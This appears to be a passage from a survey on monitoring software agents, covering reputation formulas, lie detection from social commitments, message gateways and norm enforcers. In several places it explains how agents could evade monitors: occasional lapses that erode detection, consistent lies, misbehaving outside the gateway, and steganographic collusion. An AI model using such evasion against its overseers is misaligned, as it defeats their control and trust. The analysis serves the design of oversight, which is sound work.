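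A monitor can also have systematic gaps that nobody is exploiting. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automated checks on an agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation. In one batch of test conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring faults, of which the checks had caught two. In another batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the checks had flagged none. Most of the misses were faults that can be seen only by comparing several turns of a conversation, such as an item in the cart that the customer never ordered, while a reply in the wrong language was easier to catch.

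Poor observation was only part of the reason. In 220 conversations, the language model acting as judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about the cart or order confirmation. None of the notes affected the pass-or-fail verdict, because the program that issues it responds only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. The detection rate therefore depends on where in the process it is measured, and what matters for reputation is the rate in the verdicts that other agents eventually receive.

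The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help when a monitor never reports anything. If p is 0, the formula gives zero or a negative number, even though the reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a silent monitor gives no information about the true rate without independent data. The algebra applies to other systems, but their percentages may not, because the data come from one deployment and from generated conversations that over-represent the hard cases, and a single analyst established the 23 defects.

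### Counting good and bad conduct

A fixed-step score of 0.8 can belong to a newcomer or to an agent with hundreds of verdicts behind it. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, propose a method that keeps the two apart. The system stores r, the amount of good feedback about an agent, and s, the amount of bad feedback. From these it derives a beta distribution, a curve over the possible probabilities that the agent will behave well next time. The curve's expected value is

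(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

An agent with no record gets 0.5. Seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8, and so do 79 good and 19 bad. The standard deviation is 0.12 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, so an observer who has the counts can tell how much to rely on each score. Jøsang and Ismail show agents only the expected value, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. This hides the difference in reliability, so the two counts would be more useful to an agent choosing a partner.

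Under perfect observation, the beta score settles at the agent's compliance rate. An agent that drops every fourth query ends with a score near 0.75, whereas fixed-step updates would bring its score close to 1. Each neighbour can decide whether 0.75 is good enough. Observation errors also bias the beta score, because it settles at 1 − p, where p is the probability that an observation records a violation. With a detection rate of d = 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of f = 0.1, an agent that violates half the time ends at 0.65 and an honest one at 0.9. An observer who doesn't know the error rates would overrate the violator and underrate the honest agent.

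Several observers' records can be combined by adding up the r values and the s values separately. Jøsang and Ismail require the records to be independent, so that no feedback counts twice. In the file-sharing network, the records meet this requirement if only the sender's controller receives each verdict, because each neighbour's record then covers different queries. Pooling them gives an estimate sooner. If all the neighbours' controllers receive every verdict, they hold copies of the same record, and adding them up would make the result look several times more certain than it is.

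Old feedback can also mislead, because agents change. If an agent has 100 good outcomes and then starts violating the norm half the time, its beta score stays above 0.8 for another 64 occasions. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply the stored counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new outcome. A factor of 1 keeps all past outcomes at full weight, while a factor of 0 keeps only the latest one.

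Forgetting makes the score react faster but keeps it noisy. With a factor of 0.9, the score is about as precise as a plain average of 19 observations, however long the agent has been around. For an agent that violates half the time, this leaves a margin of error of about 0.22 even under perfect observation. Keeping the margin within 0.1 requires a factor of about 0.98, and the score then takes correspondingly longer to reflect a change in behavior.

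A patient cheat can exploit any of these averages. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on the auction site eBay for 135,805 dollars. Two of them had good ratings, earned through honest sales and by rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. A monitor with perfect detection would have recorded the honest sales correctly and given no warning. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that a seller cannot use many cheap sales to build the rating needed for an expensive fraud. They also assume that every agent is authenticated and cannot change its identity, which is a strong assumption for an open system.

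### Reputations that do not last

The calculations so far treat v as fixed, but an agent that understands how its reputation works may adjust its conduct in response. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that under imperfect monitoring an agent cannot indefinitely keep a reputation for conduct that goes against its own interest.

The model has one long-lived player facing a series of opponents who each play once. The long-lived player is one of two types. The committed type always behaves the same way, like an agent built to relay every query. The ordinary type does whatever serves it best over time. The opponents don't know which type they face. They see only an imperfect public signal of each action and use it to update their beliefs. The long-lived player's reputation is the probability they assign to it being the committed type.

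In one of their examples, the long-lived player gains 1 by misbehaving, whatever the opponent does, and an opponent wants to cooperate only if good behaviour is more likely than not. The player would earn 2 per round if it always behaved well and opponents always cooperated, but only 1 if it always misbehaved and they never cooperated. If everyone knows that the player is the ordinary type, and it is patient enough, the most it can average is 2 − f/(d − f) in the notation used here, provided d > 2f. With d = 0.6 and f = 0.1, this is 1.8. The loss comes from false alarms, because opponents must sometimes punish a player that behaved well in order to deter misbehaviour.

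The opponents' uncertainty about the player's type helps the player at first. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1992 that a sufficiently patient player can then expect an average payoff from the start of the game that is close to 2 or better. Cripps and colleagues proved that if the player is in fact the ordinary type, the opponents' belief that the player is the committed type falls to zero over time with probability one in every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone).

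The longer the opponents have watched, the less any one signal changes their belief, so a single lapse eventually does the player almost no harm. The ordinary type therefore has a reason to lapse occasionally. Over many rounds, these lapses change how often each signal appears, and the opponents learn which type they face. If monitoring were perfect, a single lapse would expose the player at once, and fear of exposure could sustain the reputation forever.

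The theorem rests on three assumptions, and for a monitor with only two verdicts, two of them are conditions on d and f. Every signal must be possible after every action, so both rates must lie strictly between 0 and 1. The opponents must also be able to use the signals to tell the actions apart in the long run, so d and f must differ. A low detection rate is therefore not enough for the theorem to apply. For example, if f is zero, the first recorded violation proves that the agent isn't committed, however many violations the monitor missed before. The third assumption is that the opponents have a single best response to the committed type and that the ordinary type would rather not behave like the committed type in a one-off encounter. Relaying other agents' queries meets the second half.

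A network of controllers differs from the model in several ways. Neighbours deal with each other repeatedly, whereas the opponents in the basic model play once. Cripps and colleagues extend the theorem to long-lived opponents under further conditions. Each controller also keeps its own score for an agent, and the agent may not know that score. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies private reputations of this kind.

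The score itself is a bigger difference. The theorem assumes opponents who update probabilities correctly and respond optimally, and the fixed-step controllers do neither. A recorded violation lowers a fixed-step score by 0.02 however long the agent's history is. The agent can still violate almost a third of the time without lasting damage to its score. A beta score without forgetting behaves more like the theorem's opponents. One violation lowers it by about 0.08 after eight good outcomes, but by only about 0.001 after a thousand. An established agent could therefore commit many violations before its score fell much, although this is an analogy that the theorem doesn't prove.

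The theorem also doesn't give the time a reputation takes to wear out. An agent might leave the system long before then, in which case the early rounds matter most, and reputation does work in those. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs some way to continually renew uncertainty about a player's type. Software may already do this, because a maker can replace an agent's program at any time, which gives the neighbours reason to start learning again. If the new version keeps the old name, a system without a forgetting factor would still judge it largely by the old version's conduct.

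## Detecting lies from observed messages

The controllers in the file-sharing network check whether an agent passes queries on, but not whether its answers are true. Muller and Vercouter had worked on false answers in *Decentralized Monitoring of Agent Communications with a Reputation Model* (2005), before they built that network with Grizard. In their earlier design, agents look for lies by comparing messages, without controllers.

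Muller and Vercouter use the example of a network of phones and desktop computers that share cinema times. A user wants to see *Shrek*, so his agent sends out a query, which spreads as in the file-sharing network, and answers come back along the same path. An agent on that path learns that the film is on at the Méliès at 7 pm, but tells the user's agent that it is on at the Royal at 8.30 and not at the Méliès. The agent may be working for the Royal or may have a bug. Muller and Vercouter call the answer a lie in both cases, because the network needs protection either way.

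### What a speaker is committed to

In everyday usage, to lie is to state something one believes to be false. An observer who cannot read an agent's beliefs cannot establish that. Muller and Vercouter therefore start from social commitments. When one agent tells another that a film is on at 7 pm, it publicly commits itself to that statement, whatever it privately believes. Anyone who sees the message can record the commitment in seven fields:

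c(uid, debt, cred, utt_time, content, validity_time, state).

The debtor (debt) is the agent that made the statement, and the creditor (cred) is the agent that received it. The other fields hold an identifying number, the time of the statement, the statement itself as a logical formula, the period for which the commitment holds, and the commitment's current state. In one example, agent 6 commits to agent 4 at 8 in the morning that *Shrek* will play at 7 that evening. A commitment is pending until its period begins and then active, and it can end as fulfilled, violated or cancelled. The observer keeps a separate store of commitments for each pair of debtor and creditor.

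*Logical formalization of social commitments* explains that this approach is appealing because it avoids strong assumptions about agents' internal states, so outsiders can verify what a message commits its sender to. The same paper objects that commitments are then completely unrelated to the agents' reasoning. A monitor in an open system loses little, since it could not have observed that reasoning anyway. But under this approach, "lie" roughly means a contradiction that the speaker has not withdrawn. This definition can cover an honest agent that forgets to correct itself and may miss a dishonest one that never contradicts itself.

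### Finding a contradiction

Two commitments are inconsistent if their contents contradict each other and each of them is pending, active or fulfilled. Cancelled and violated commitments don't count. With the notation shortened, the norm for an agent *a* is

O(¬(In_a(t) ∪ Out_a(t) → ⊥)).

In_a(t) is the set of commitments that others have made to *a* by time *t*, and Out_a(t) is the set that *a* has made to others. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction and O for "it ought to be the case that". An agent can break this norm in three ways.

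| Contradiction | Example | How agent *a* can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| In sending | *a* tells one agent that the film is on at the Méliès and another that it is not | Cancel the first statement before making the second |
| In transmitting | *a* hears that the film is on, then tells someone that it is not | Refuse the statement it received before sending its own |
| In receiving | *a* hears from one agent that the film is on and from another that it is not | Refuse at least one of the two statements |

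An agent can commit a contradiction in receiving without sending anything. Two neighbours that disagree, or that want to cause trouble, can put it in breach by sending it conflicting statements, and it stays in breach until it refuses one of the statements.

The norm also causes a problem for honest relays. An agent that passes on conflicting answers from two sources contradicts itself in the messages it sends. To comply, it has to drop one answer, and the user never learns that the sources disagreed. A relay could avoid this by naming its sources, since "agent 5 says it is on" and "agent 6 says it is not" can both be true. In the cinema example, however, a relayed answer counts as the relay's own commitment.

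The definition compares commitments two at a time, so it misses some contradictions. Suppose an agent says that only one of the two cinemas is showing *Shrek* tonight, then that the Méliès is showing it, then that the Royal is. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three. An observer could test larger groups of statements, but the number of groups doubles with every commitment it stores.

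Fulfilled commitments continue to count, so "the box office is open", said truthfully at noon, would contradict "the box office is closed", said truthfully at midnight. Statements therefore have to include the time they refer to, as those about film times in the example do.

### From a contradiction to a verdict

For example, agent S tells agent A at 8.00 that *Shrek* is on at the Méliès at 7 pm. At 8.10, S tells agent B that the film is not on there tonight. The second message passes through A, so A sees both statements and B sees only the second.

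A's record now holds two active commitments with S as the debtor, and they contradict each other. B's record holds one commitment, which contradicts nothing, so B has no reason to suspect S. A proceeds in three steps:

1. A sends S copies of the two messages and says that it suspects a lie.
2. S replies, if it can, with a message that removes the contradiction.
3. If the contradiction still stands, A treats S as a liar and updates its opinion of S.

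Suppose S had learned at 8.05 that the Méliès had changed its programme, and had sent A a cancellation that never arrived. S can now produce the cancellation, and A corrects its record. This norm allows agents to change their minds as long as they withdraw the old statement first. A avoids a false alarm caused only by a gap in its own record because it asks S before judging.

In their discussion of the norm, Muller and Vercouter require proof that S cancelled one commitment before creating the other, but their three steps mention only a message that cancels the contradiction. If a cancellation written after the accusation were enough, a liar could escape every accusation by withdrawing the lie. The stricter version requires timestamps that S cannot fake. Muller and Vercouter assume that the messaging software prevents an agent from denying a message that others observed, but S could still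 invent a cancellation and date it 8.05 unless the software also supplies the date.

S may also have been repeating what another agent told it. Muller and Vercouter address relayed claims when an agent receives conflicting statements from two senders. For example, agent X hears from V that the film is on and from Y that it is not. X sends the conflicting messages to both senders, and perhaps to other agents it trusts, and each can argue for a statement or show where it came from. Y shows a message in which W made the same claim, which shifts the responsibility to W. W then shows that V had sent it that claim. X now knows that V told X one thing and W the opposite, so V is the liar, while Y and W only passed the claim on.

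If V had been consistent and W had vouched for the claim itself, the two might simply hold different beliefs. Muller and Vercouter leave such differences of opinion to a separate argumentation process, in which the agents try to reach a consensus. Tracing a claim also depends on cooperation, because any agent along the way may ignore the request. An agent that has deleted the message it relied on cannot pass the responsibility back.

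### Sharing evidence

A can now warn B about S in two ways. It can forward the two contradictory messages, in which case B can run the consistency test for itself. Or it can just report that it has lowered its opinion of S. Muller and Vercouter keep these kinds of evidence apart and give each agent up to three reputation values for another agent, plus a default:

- direct experience, from messages in which the agent has itself detected lies or found sincerity;
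- observations, from messages that others have forwarded;
- evaluations, from opinions that others have reported;
- a general disposition to trust, which is the same for every agent about which nothing is known.

They rank direct experience highest. Other agents may lie about what they saw or have an unreliable view of the traffic, and their opinions also depend on how they interpreted it.

Forwarding messages also lets observers detect a contradiction when two of them have each seen only half of it. Suppose each of five observers sees any given message with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and S has contradicted itself in two messages. A single observer sees both messages with probability 0.04. If the five share only their verdicts, the chance that at least one of them has caught S is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. If they pool their messages, the chance that they have both is (1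 − 0.8⁵)², or about 45%. The drawback is that all five then learn what S has been telling its partners.

Forwarded messages can also mislead. A might send B the two contradictory statements but omit the cancellation that S produced in its defence, so B should let S respond to the accusation before reaching a verdict. Muller and Vercouter acknowledge that a lie told during lie detection can make a liar look sincere or a sincere agent look like a liar. They suggest applying the same detection process to these messages, but leave that to future work. In the meantime, agents can reject reports from senders with a low reputation.

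### Deciding whether to believe the next message

Each reputation value ranges from −1 (strong distrust) to +1 (strong trust). Muller and Vercouter added a separate value, "unknown", for agents without a record, because any starting number would treat newcomers as if they had a past. A high number would make the system vulnerable to malicious newcomers, and a low one would disadvantage honest newcomers.

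When a message arrives, the recipient first checks its direct experience with the sender. If that value is above an upper threshold, the recipient trusts the message. If it is below a lower threshold, the recipient rejects the message. If the value is unknown or lies between the two thresholds, the recipient moves on to observations, then to evaluations, and finally to its general disposition. Each kind of reputation can have its own thresholds.

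Muller and Vercouter don't prescribe a formula for computing the values. One candidate is the rescaled score of Jøsang and Ismail, (r − s)/(r + s + 2), where r would count apparently sincere messages and s detected lies. Suppose B trusts above 0.6 and distrusts below −0.3 for every kind of reputation, and S has sent B two messages that seemed sincere. B's direct score for S is then 0.5, which is between the two thresholds, so B considers the evidence of one lie that A forwarded. This gives an observation score of about −0.33, and B rejects S's next message. If S had sent B four such messages instead, the direct score would be 0.67, and B would trust S without considering A's evidence.

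An agent can therefore keep the trust of its regular partners by telling them the truth while lying to everyone else. Merging all the evidence into one number would prevent this, but it would also give false reports more influence over agents with good evidence of their own.

A recipient that rates a newcomer "unknown" must still decide how to treat it, and with no other evidence it falls back on its general disposition. The rating at least makes clear that this is a guess, which a starting score of 0.8 would hide.

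### The L.I.A.R. model

*Using Social Commitments to Control the Agents’ Freedom of Speech* (Muller and Vercouter, 2006) again uses obligations to limit what agents may communicate, and reputation to represent their honesty. *L.I.A.R.* (Muller and Vercouter, 2008) describes a broader model developed from this approach. Muller and Vercouter call the model a form of social control, meaning that the agents set up the control among themselves and it adapts as they interact.

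L.I.A.R. still represents what agents have said to one another as social commitments. It adds models of social norms and social policies, which agents use to define acceptable interactions and evaluate the ones they observe. A reputation model then lets any agent sanction its peers. The 2005 design was built around a single norm, consistency. Because L.I.A.R. models norms separately, a network could in principle also require, for example, that agents answer within a minute. An observer could check this from the message times without knowing whether the answers were true.

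The 2005 chapter contains no experiments, but Muller and Vercouter did test L.I.A.R. in a peer-to-peer network of agents. According to their abstract, the model computes adaptive reputation levels "quickly, precisely and efficiently", and these levels enable agents to isolate harmful peers and identify good ones to keep dealing with. This is encouraging, but its value for another network depends on how the harmful agents in the test behaved. Any method that relies on comparing messages can easily identify agents that often contradict themselves in front of several neighbours, but would have much more difficulty with an agent that tells everyone the same falsehood.

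### Lies that contradict nothing

Suppose S wants to send customers to the Royal, so whenever an agent asks, S says that the Méliès isn't showing *Shrek*. Its statements all agree, so there is no contradiction in sending. If the agent of the Méliès had told S otherwise, an observer who saw that message could detect a contradiction in transmitting. If S made the claim up without receiving any answer, no such message exists. A user's agent that hears the truth from the Méliès then holds two conflicting statements, but both senders can stand by what they said, so the case looks like a difference of opinion. An agent that invents a falsehood is therefore harder to catch than one that distorts a true answer.

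Muller and Vercouter accept that some lies will go undetected, either because the speaker never contradicts itself or because no observer has seen enough of its messages. They therefore rely on reputation. Once an agent has been caught lying, others reject its later messages, including lies that nobody could have detected individually. This works against careless liars, but a liar that has never been caught has no bad record. If observers count every uncontradicted message as sincere, its reputation even improves with each lie.

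A user who walked to the Méliès and found the film playing would have the best evidence against S. Marking a commitment as violated seems the natural way to record this, but the detection process that Muller and Vercouter describe starts from contradictory messages, and the consistency norm disregards violated commitments. An observer that could check some statements against the world would also catch consistent liars, but it would need information beyond the messages.

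In *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, Yu and Singh model particular kinds of deception in ratings and study how to detect agents that follow them. Muller and Vercouter object that nobody can predict every form of deception in an open system, so they prefer to define correct behaviour and treat departures from it as suspect. Their approach covers unforeseen forms of lying, provided that these produce a contradiction. A model of a particular deception might recognise a consistent liar by some other pattern in its conduct, but only if somebody had anticipated that pattern.

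The other difficulty is that each observer has only a partial record. Muller and Vercouter reject the data-mining methods that banks and telephone companies might use against fraud, partly because each agent holds only a small part of the traffic and would detect little. Having so few messages also limits the search for contradictions. They suggest forwarding messages and also deploying special agents that are "able to spy communications". The controllers of Grizard and colleagues would suit this purpose well, because each would have both messages whenever its own agent contradicted itself.

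Besides public messages, the method also needs agents to make their statements in a shared logical language, cancel those they no longer stand by, keep messages they may need as evidence, and answer accusations. Muller and Vercouter describe L.I.A.R. as non-intrusive with regard to agents' internal functioning, and none of these duties restricts how an agent reasons. But an agent's maker must write code for them, so the method's demands are closer to those of required reports than to those of passive reading. An honest agent whose maker left out cancellations would count as a liar the first time it passed on a change to a cinema's programme.

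Many current agents do not use a shared logical language, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that they often communicate in unstructured or free-form ways. An observer would then have to decide whether "the Méliès has it at seven" contradicts "you won't get into the Méliès tonight", which might mean only that the film is sold out. The observer could miss a contradiction or see one that isn't there. The same paper warns that seemingly benign agents could collude through steganography, which hides one message inside another that looks harmless. An observer might then store every sentence two agents exchange, find them all consistent, and still miss what the agents had agreed.

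## Gateways and shared records in agent organisations

A controller in the file-sharing network can miss a message because the message reaches its destination whether or not the controller sees it. A gateway, the fourth position on the scale of demands, handles every message that arrives because agents can reach one another only through it.

### Governors in an electronic institution

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes software that runs electronic institutions, which are online settings with stated rules about who may say what and when. In the example market, traders meet in one "room" and move to another for a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices. Each auction follows a protocol that lists its possible states and the messages that can move it from one to the next.

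AMELI assigns a governor to every agent that enters, and the agent can communicate only with its governor. A bid then takes the following route:

1. The buyer sends the bid to its governor.
2. The governor forwards it to the scene manager, a component that tracks the current state of the auction.
3. The scene manager checks the bid against the protocol.
4. If the bid is valid, the scene manager updates the auction and sends the bid to the recipients' governors, which deliver it. Otherwise the bid goes no further, and the governor tells the buyer that it failed.

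In the run that Esteva and colleagues show, a buyer called BIGWire tries to bid for 0 units at 18 euros, and the scene manager rejects the bid. The operator's screen displays failed attempts like this one as well as valid messages. A clean record means little here, but refused bids suggest that an agent misunderstands the rules or is testing them. A market operator could compute a reputation from these attempts, though Esteva and colleagues don't.

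AMELI's only requirements for an agent's design are that the agent can open a communication channel to its governor and use the governor's message format.

Governors also track obligations. When a buyer accepts an offer, its governor adds an obligation to pay and removes it once the buyer sends the payment message. The governor can block an invalid bid, but it cannot make the buyer pay. Esteva and colleagues describe how the governor informs the buyer of the obligation, but not what happens if the buyer ignores it.

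### A law at every agent

Minsky and Ungureanu's *Law-Governed Interaction* distributes the checking among the agents' controllers instead of giving it to a scene manager. A group of agents adopts a "law", a program that determines what happens when a member sends or receives a message. Each member has a controller, which runs the law and stores facts about the member that the member cannot change. A message passes through the sender's controller and then the recipient's, whereas the controllers of Grizard and colleagues do not carry messages. The sender's controller attaches a short fingerprint of its law, and the recipient's controller accepts the message only if the fingerprint matches its own law.

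The main example is a database that too many queries could overload. Each client has a query budget, and its controller forwards a query only if the budget is above zero, then reduces the budget by one. A regulator hands out budgets, and clients can transfer part of theirs to one another. New members start with a budget of zero, so a client that has used up its budget gains nothing by returning under a new name, unlike a cheat in the file-sharing network.

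Controllers can enforce some obligations. In one version of the law, a client that sends no query for ten seconds must give its budget back. The controller runs a timer and returns the budget without waiting for the client to comply. It can do this because it holds the budget, but it could not ship a seller's goods.

Minsky and Ungureanu estimate the delay that this arrangement adds. If a message between distant networks takes 100 milliseconds, controllers on the agents' own machines add about 2 milliseconds. This assumes that a controller needs 1 millisecond to apply the law, but their prototype took 3.5, which would raise the added delay to about 7. Placing both controllers on trusted machines elsewhere on the internet guards against tampering but adds about 200 milliseconds, tripling the delivery time, although they say this delay can often be reduced.

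Joining such a group is voluntary, but if the database accepts only queries sent under the law, a client that wants its data must join. *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks* (Minsky, 2014) proposes building this kind of control into a system as a framework that governs all message flow and is "oblivious of the code" of the components.

### Where the record ends

A gateway can record every message that passes through it. In law-governed interaction, a message has no effect unless a controller forwards it, so the detection rate is 1 and the false alarm rate is 0 if the law expresses the norm correctly and the controllers work. Serban uses this approach as the basis for monitoring large open systems.

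The record has to come from the controllers, because the message a recipient gets may differ from the one sent. A law can alter a message on the way or even give a false name for its sender, which Minsky and Ungureanu consider useful in some cases. An agent that rated others by the messages it received could then blame the wrong agent.

The record contains nothing about what happens outside the gateway. Minsky and Ungureanu acknowledge that a law covers only messages, not what agents do internally. Two traders who meet in an AMELI market could exchange addresses and settle their deal by email, and the market's record would show no trade between them. A database client could use a private connection to pass its results to an agent that has no budget.

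Even a recorded message may be weak evidence of what it reports. AMELI's governors work from the messages that agents send and receive, so a payment message clears the buyer's obligation whether or not any money has moved. Only the bank can confirm the transfer, unless the institution also runs the accounts.

Agents also know where these gaps are, so one can behave perfectly inside the gateway and misbehave outside it without harming its record.

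### Agents that know nothing of norms

Both gateways require agents to send their messages through a special component. Criado, Argente and colleagues (2012), in *A Distributed Architecture for Enforcing Norms in Open MAS*, also want to serve agents that were never programmed to reason about norms. They build enforcement into Magentix, a platform for open multi-agent systems that produces a stream of events describing its activity. Components subscribe to the types of event they need instead of reading all the traffic.

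A norm in this system has the form

n = ⟨D, T, A, E, C, S, R⟩.

D is the norm's type, either obligation or prohibition, and T is the role it applies to. A is the event that activates the norm, E is the event that ends it, and C is the required or forbidden event. S is the sanction and R is the reward.

Suppose a market requires every seller to publish a price list after the market opens and before trading starts. When the market opens, a component called the Norm Manager activates the norm. A second component, the Norm Enforcer, opens an entry for each seller and waits for its price list. It rewards a seller that publishes in time and sanctions one that hasn't published when trading starts. It also sanctions a seller that gives up its role before publishing, but not one that the platform has expelled. Each sanction or reward produces another event, which agents that understand norms can use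 to choose partners.

A simple seller agent can therefore take part without any code for norms, and the platform still sanctions other agents that break them. But the seller may not be able to determine why it has been sanctioned, and it cannot avoid a bad partner unless its developer adds code that reads the sanction events.

Criado and colleagues criticise law-governed interaction because its norms can refer only to messages that a single agent sends or receives, so a norm cannot place one agent under an obligation because of a message that another sent independently. Minsky and Ungureanu's answer is to write a law that routes every message through one coordinator, but this brings back the bottleneck they wanted to avoid. Subscribing to events from several agents is a neater solution.

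The event system has its own weaknesses. As printed, an activated norm binds every agent in the role, so a norm requiring only the winner of an auction to pay would need a separate role for the winner. A more serious weakness is that the platform's code generates general events, but application-specific events come from agents or shared tools. The Norm Enforcer listens for events that originate with the agent under observation, so for a price list, the seller could be reporting its own compliance. In that case, the system is closer to requiring reports than to recording at the host.

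Criado and colleagues leave norms about events outside the institution to future work. They also report no measurements, so their claim that subscriptions are more efficient than overhearing all messages is plausible but untested.

### An artifact that publishes evaluations

*Instrumenting Multi-agent Organisations with Artifacts to Support Reputation Processes* (Hübner, Vercouter and Boissier, 2009) adds reputation to an infrastructure that already blocks some actions. The organisation assigns roles to agents, divides joint projects ("schemes") into goals, and groups the goals into missions that agents commit to. Agents act on the organisation through artifacts, shared software tools with no goals of their own. For example, an agent requests a role from the group artifact. *Instrumenting multi-agent organisations with organisational artifacts and agents* (Hübner, Boissier and colleagues,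 2010) presents the wider approach, which also aims to help application agents take part in monitoring.

A reputation artifact collects information from the other artifacts and publishes an evaluation of each agent. Hübner and colleagues follow Conte and Paolucci in treating reputation as a shared voice that circulates in a group, so the artifact's evaluation can influence an agent's reputation but is not the reputation itself. They also note that a frequent violator might have a better reputation in an organisation where everyone breaks the rules.

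The evaluation combines three criteria, each between 0 and 1. Obedience is the share of its obligations that an agent has fulfilled:

o = obliged goals achieved / all obliged goals.

Pro-activeness measures work beyond the agent's obligations:

p = goals achieved without an obligation / (number of goals × number of schemes).

Results measure whether the agent's projects succeed, whoever was responsible:

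r = successful schemes the agent took part in / all schemes it took part in.

The overall evaluation is their weighted mean,

e = (γo + δp + εr) / (γ + δ + ε).

The artifact can also compute each criterion for a single role or mission.

Since the infrastructure performs these calculations, no agent needs to be trusted to rate the others, and Hübner and colleagues say one can assume the information is correct and objective. That is fair for the arithmetic, but they don't explain how the artifacts get the information that an agent has achieved a goal, such as writing a section. If the writer reports it, the evaluation depends on the writer's honesty.

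### Three papers and three authors

In one example, an organisation has tried to write three papers, each with six tasks. Bob edits all three. Alice writes a section and compiles the references for the first paper, which succeeds. Marc does the same work for the second, which fails even though everyone has completed their tasks. Alice and Marc both work on the third, which succeeds after Marc fails to compile the references and Alice does it for him.

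Hübner and colleagues set the weights to 1 for obedience, 5 for pro-activeness and 2 for results. The last column below is recalculated with pro-activeness set to zero.

| Agent | o | p | r | Evaluation | With p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 12/12 | 0/18 | 2/3 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Alice | 3/3 | 1/18 | 2/2 | 0.41 | 0.375 |
| Marc | 3/4 | 0/18 | 2/3 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Marc's results figure seems wrong. He took part in only two papers, one of which failed, so it should be 1/2, and his evaluation should be 0.22. The ranking stays the same.

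Hübner and colleagues attribute Alice's first place to pro-activeness, the criterion with the largest weight, but she would still lead without it, with 0.375. Results account for 0.083 of her 0.118 lead over Bob, and pro-activeness for only 0.035. If Alice hadn't stepped in, the third paper might have failed, which would have lowered her evaluation to 0.25, Bob's to 0.21 and Marc's to 0.09, still leaving her first. No choice of positive weights can change the ranking, because Alice does at least as well as Bob on every criterion, and Bob does at least as well as Marc.

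A summary score can mislead even if every record of who did what is correct. An agent that fulfils every obligation and takes part only in successful projects, but never does extra work, gets 0.375. Someone who sees this figure on a scale from 0 to 1 would probably take it for a poor record. High scores are also hard to reach, because pro-activeness is 1 only if an agent completes all the tasks of every paper without being obliged to do any of them.

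The large weight on pro-activeness has less effect than it seems, because the denominator includes all the organisation's work. After 100 papers, an agent that had volunteered for ten of the 600 tasks would gain only 0.01. But in a small organisation the same weight can hide violations. With three papers, one extra task adds 0.035, while missing one obligation in four subtracts 0.031. Marc could therefore have made up for the missing references by doing one of Bob's tasks.

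Timing can also distort the evaluation. Hübner and colleagues set no deadlines, so an obligation counts as violated from the moment the agent can fulfil it until the agent does. The results formula likewise treats an unfinished project as unsuccessful. Suppose Alice agrees to write a section of a fourth paper and Bob isn't involved. As soon as she can start writing, her evaluation falls from 0.41 to 0.286, slightly below Bob's 0.292. An agent looking for a partner at that moment would choose Bob, even though Alice has done nothing wrong.

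The separate figures are more useful than their mean. The artifact would show that Marc completed both of his writing tasks but only one of his two reference lists, so someone who needs a writer could reasonably hire him. Because the artifact publishes the three criteria alongside the total, an agent can also apply its own weights to them. Leaving agents to form their own opinions, as Hübner and colleagues do, is therefore a real advantage, though many agents may just read the last column.

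### Whether to block

The best argument for blocking is that it stops even an agent's first violation. A query without a budget never reaches the database, even if the client has no history and a bad reputation wouldn't deter it. Reputation takes time to build, so others are warned about a bad agent only after it has harmed someone. Minsky and Ungureanu add that members of an open group have little reason to trust one another to follow a policy unless something enforces it.

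One limit of blocking is that it cannot make an agent act. In the paper-writing organisation, writers must obey the editor, but an artifact cannot make them do so. Without access to their internal states, the artifact can hardly distinguish a writer who is working on a task from one who is ignoring it.

Breaking a rule is sometimes the right thing to do. Hübner and colleagues cite Castelfranchi's *Formalising the informal* (2003) for this view, and Criado and colleagues cite it when they say that allowing violations can be preferable. Suppose a database client has used up its budget and needs one more query to stop a faulty payment. Under the budget law, it has to find another client willing to share. If the system recorded violations instead of preventing them, the client could send the query and explain why afterwards. The designer could add an exception for emergencies, but would have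 to foresee them, and a dishonest client could falsely claim one.

Hübner and colleagues block forbidden actions that agents can perform only through an artifact, and use detection and reputation for everything else. In their example, the roles of editor and writer are incompatible, so the group artifact blocks an editor from taking the writer's role. It can do this reliably because agents can take a role only through the artifact. Writing a section doesn't go through the artifact, so the organisation leaves agents free to fail and records whether they do. Hübner and colleagues compare this to a laboratory that restricts access to its computers with passwords but cannot force a student to write a paper in English.

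This division seems sensible, although being able to block an action isn't always a good reason to do so. The choice should also depend on how much harm a violation could do and how likely justified exceptions are. For example, if a strict scheme artifact had accepted the references for the third paper only from Marc, Alice could not have stepped in.

Hübner and colleagues present pro-activeness as a way to avoid judging agents by obedience alone, since agents should sometimes break the rules. In their formula, however, results offset disobedience more than pro-activeness does. Suppose Alice had skipped her section of the third paper to compile the references, and the paper had succeeded with Marc's section alone. Her evaluation would be 0.37, compared with 0.25 if she had written her section and let the paper fail. She would lose 0.04 for disobedience but gain 0.03 for pro-activeness and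 0.13 for the paper's success.

But a violation improves an agent's results only if it helps the project succeed. If the editor orders a writer to invent references, and the writer refuses and the paper fails, the writer's obedience and results both fall. A writer that forgot the task would get the same evaluation. The formulas don't include the reason for a violation, so another agent could learn it only by asking someone who was there.

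## Inferring actions that the monitor did not see

A gateway records every action because agents can act only through it. Most monitors miss some actions, and adding enough sensors to observe them all can cost too much. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) leave the norms and sensors unchanged and infer the missing actions from the observed ones. In their black market example, the authorities cannot observe the illegal deals but can detect the money laundering that follows. The method requires nothing more of the agents, but the operator must know everything that they are able to do, and a mistake in that knowledge can lead to a verdict against an innocent agent.

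### A building with three robots

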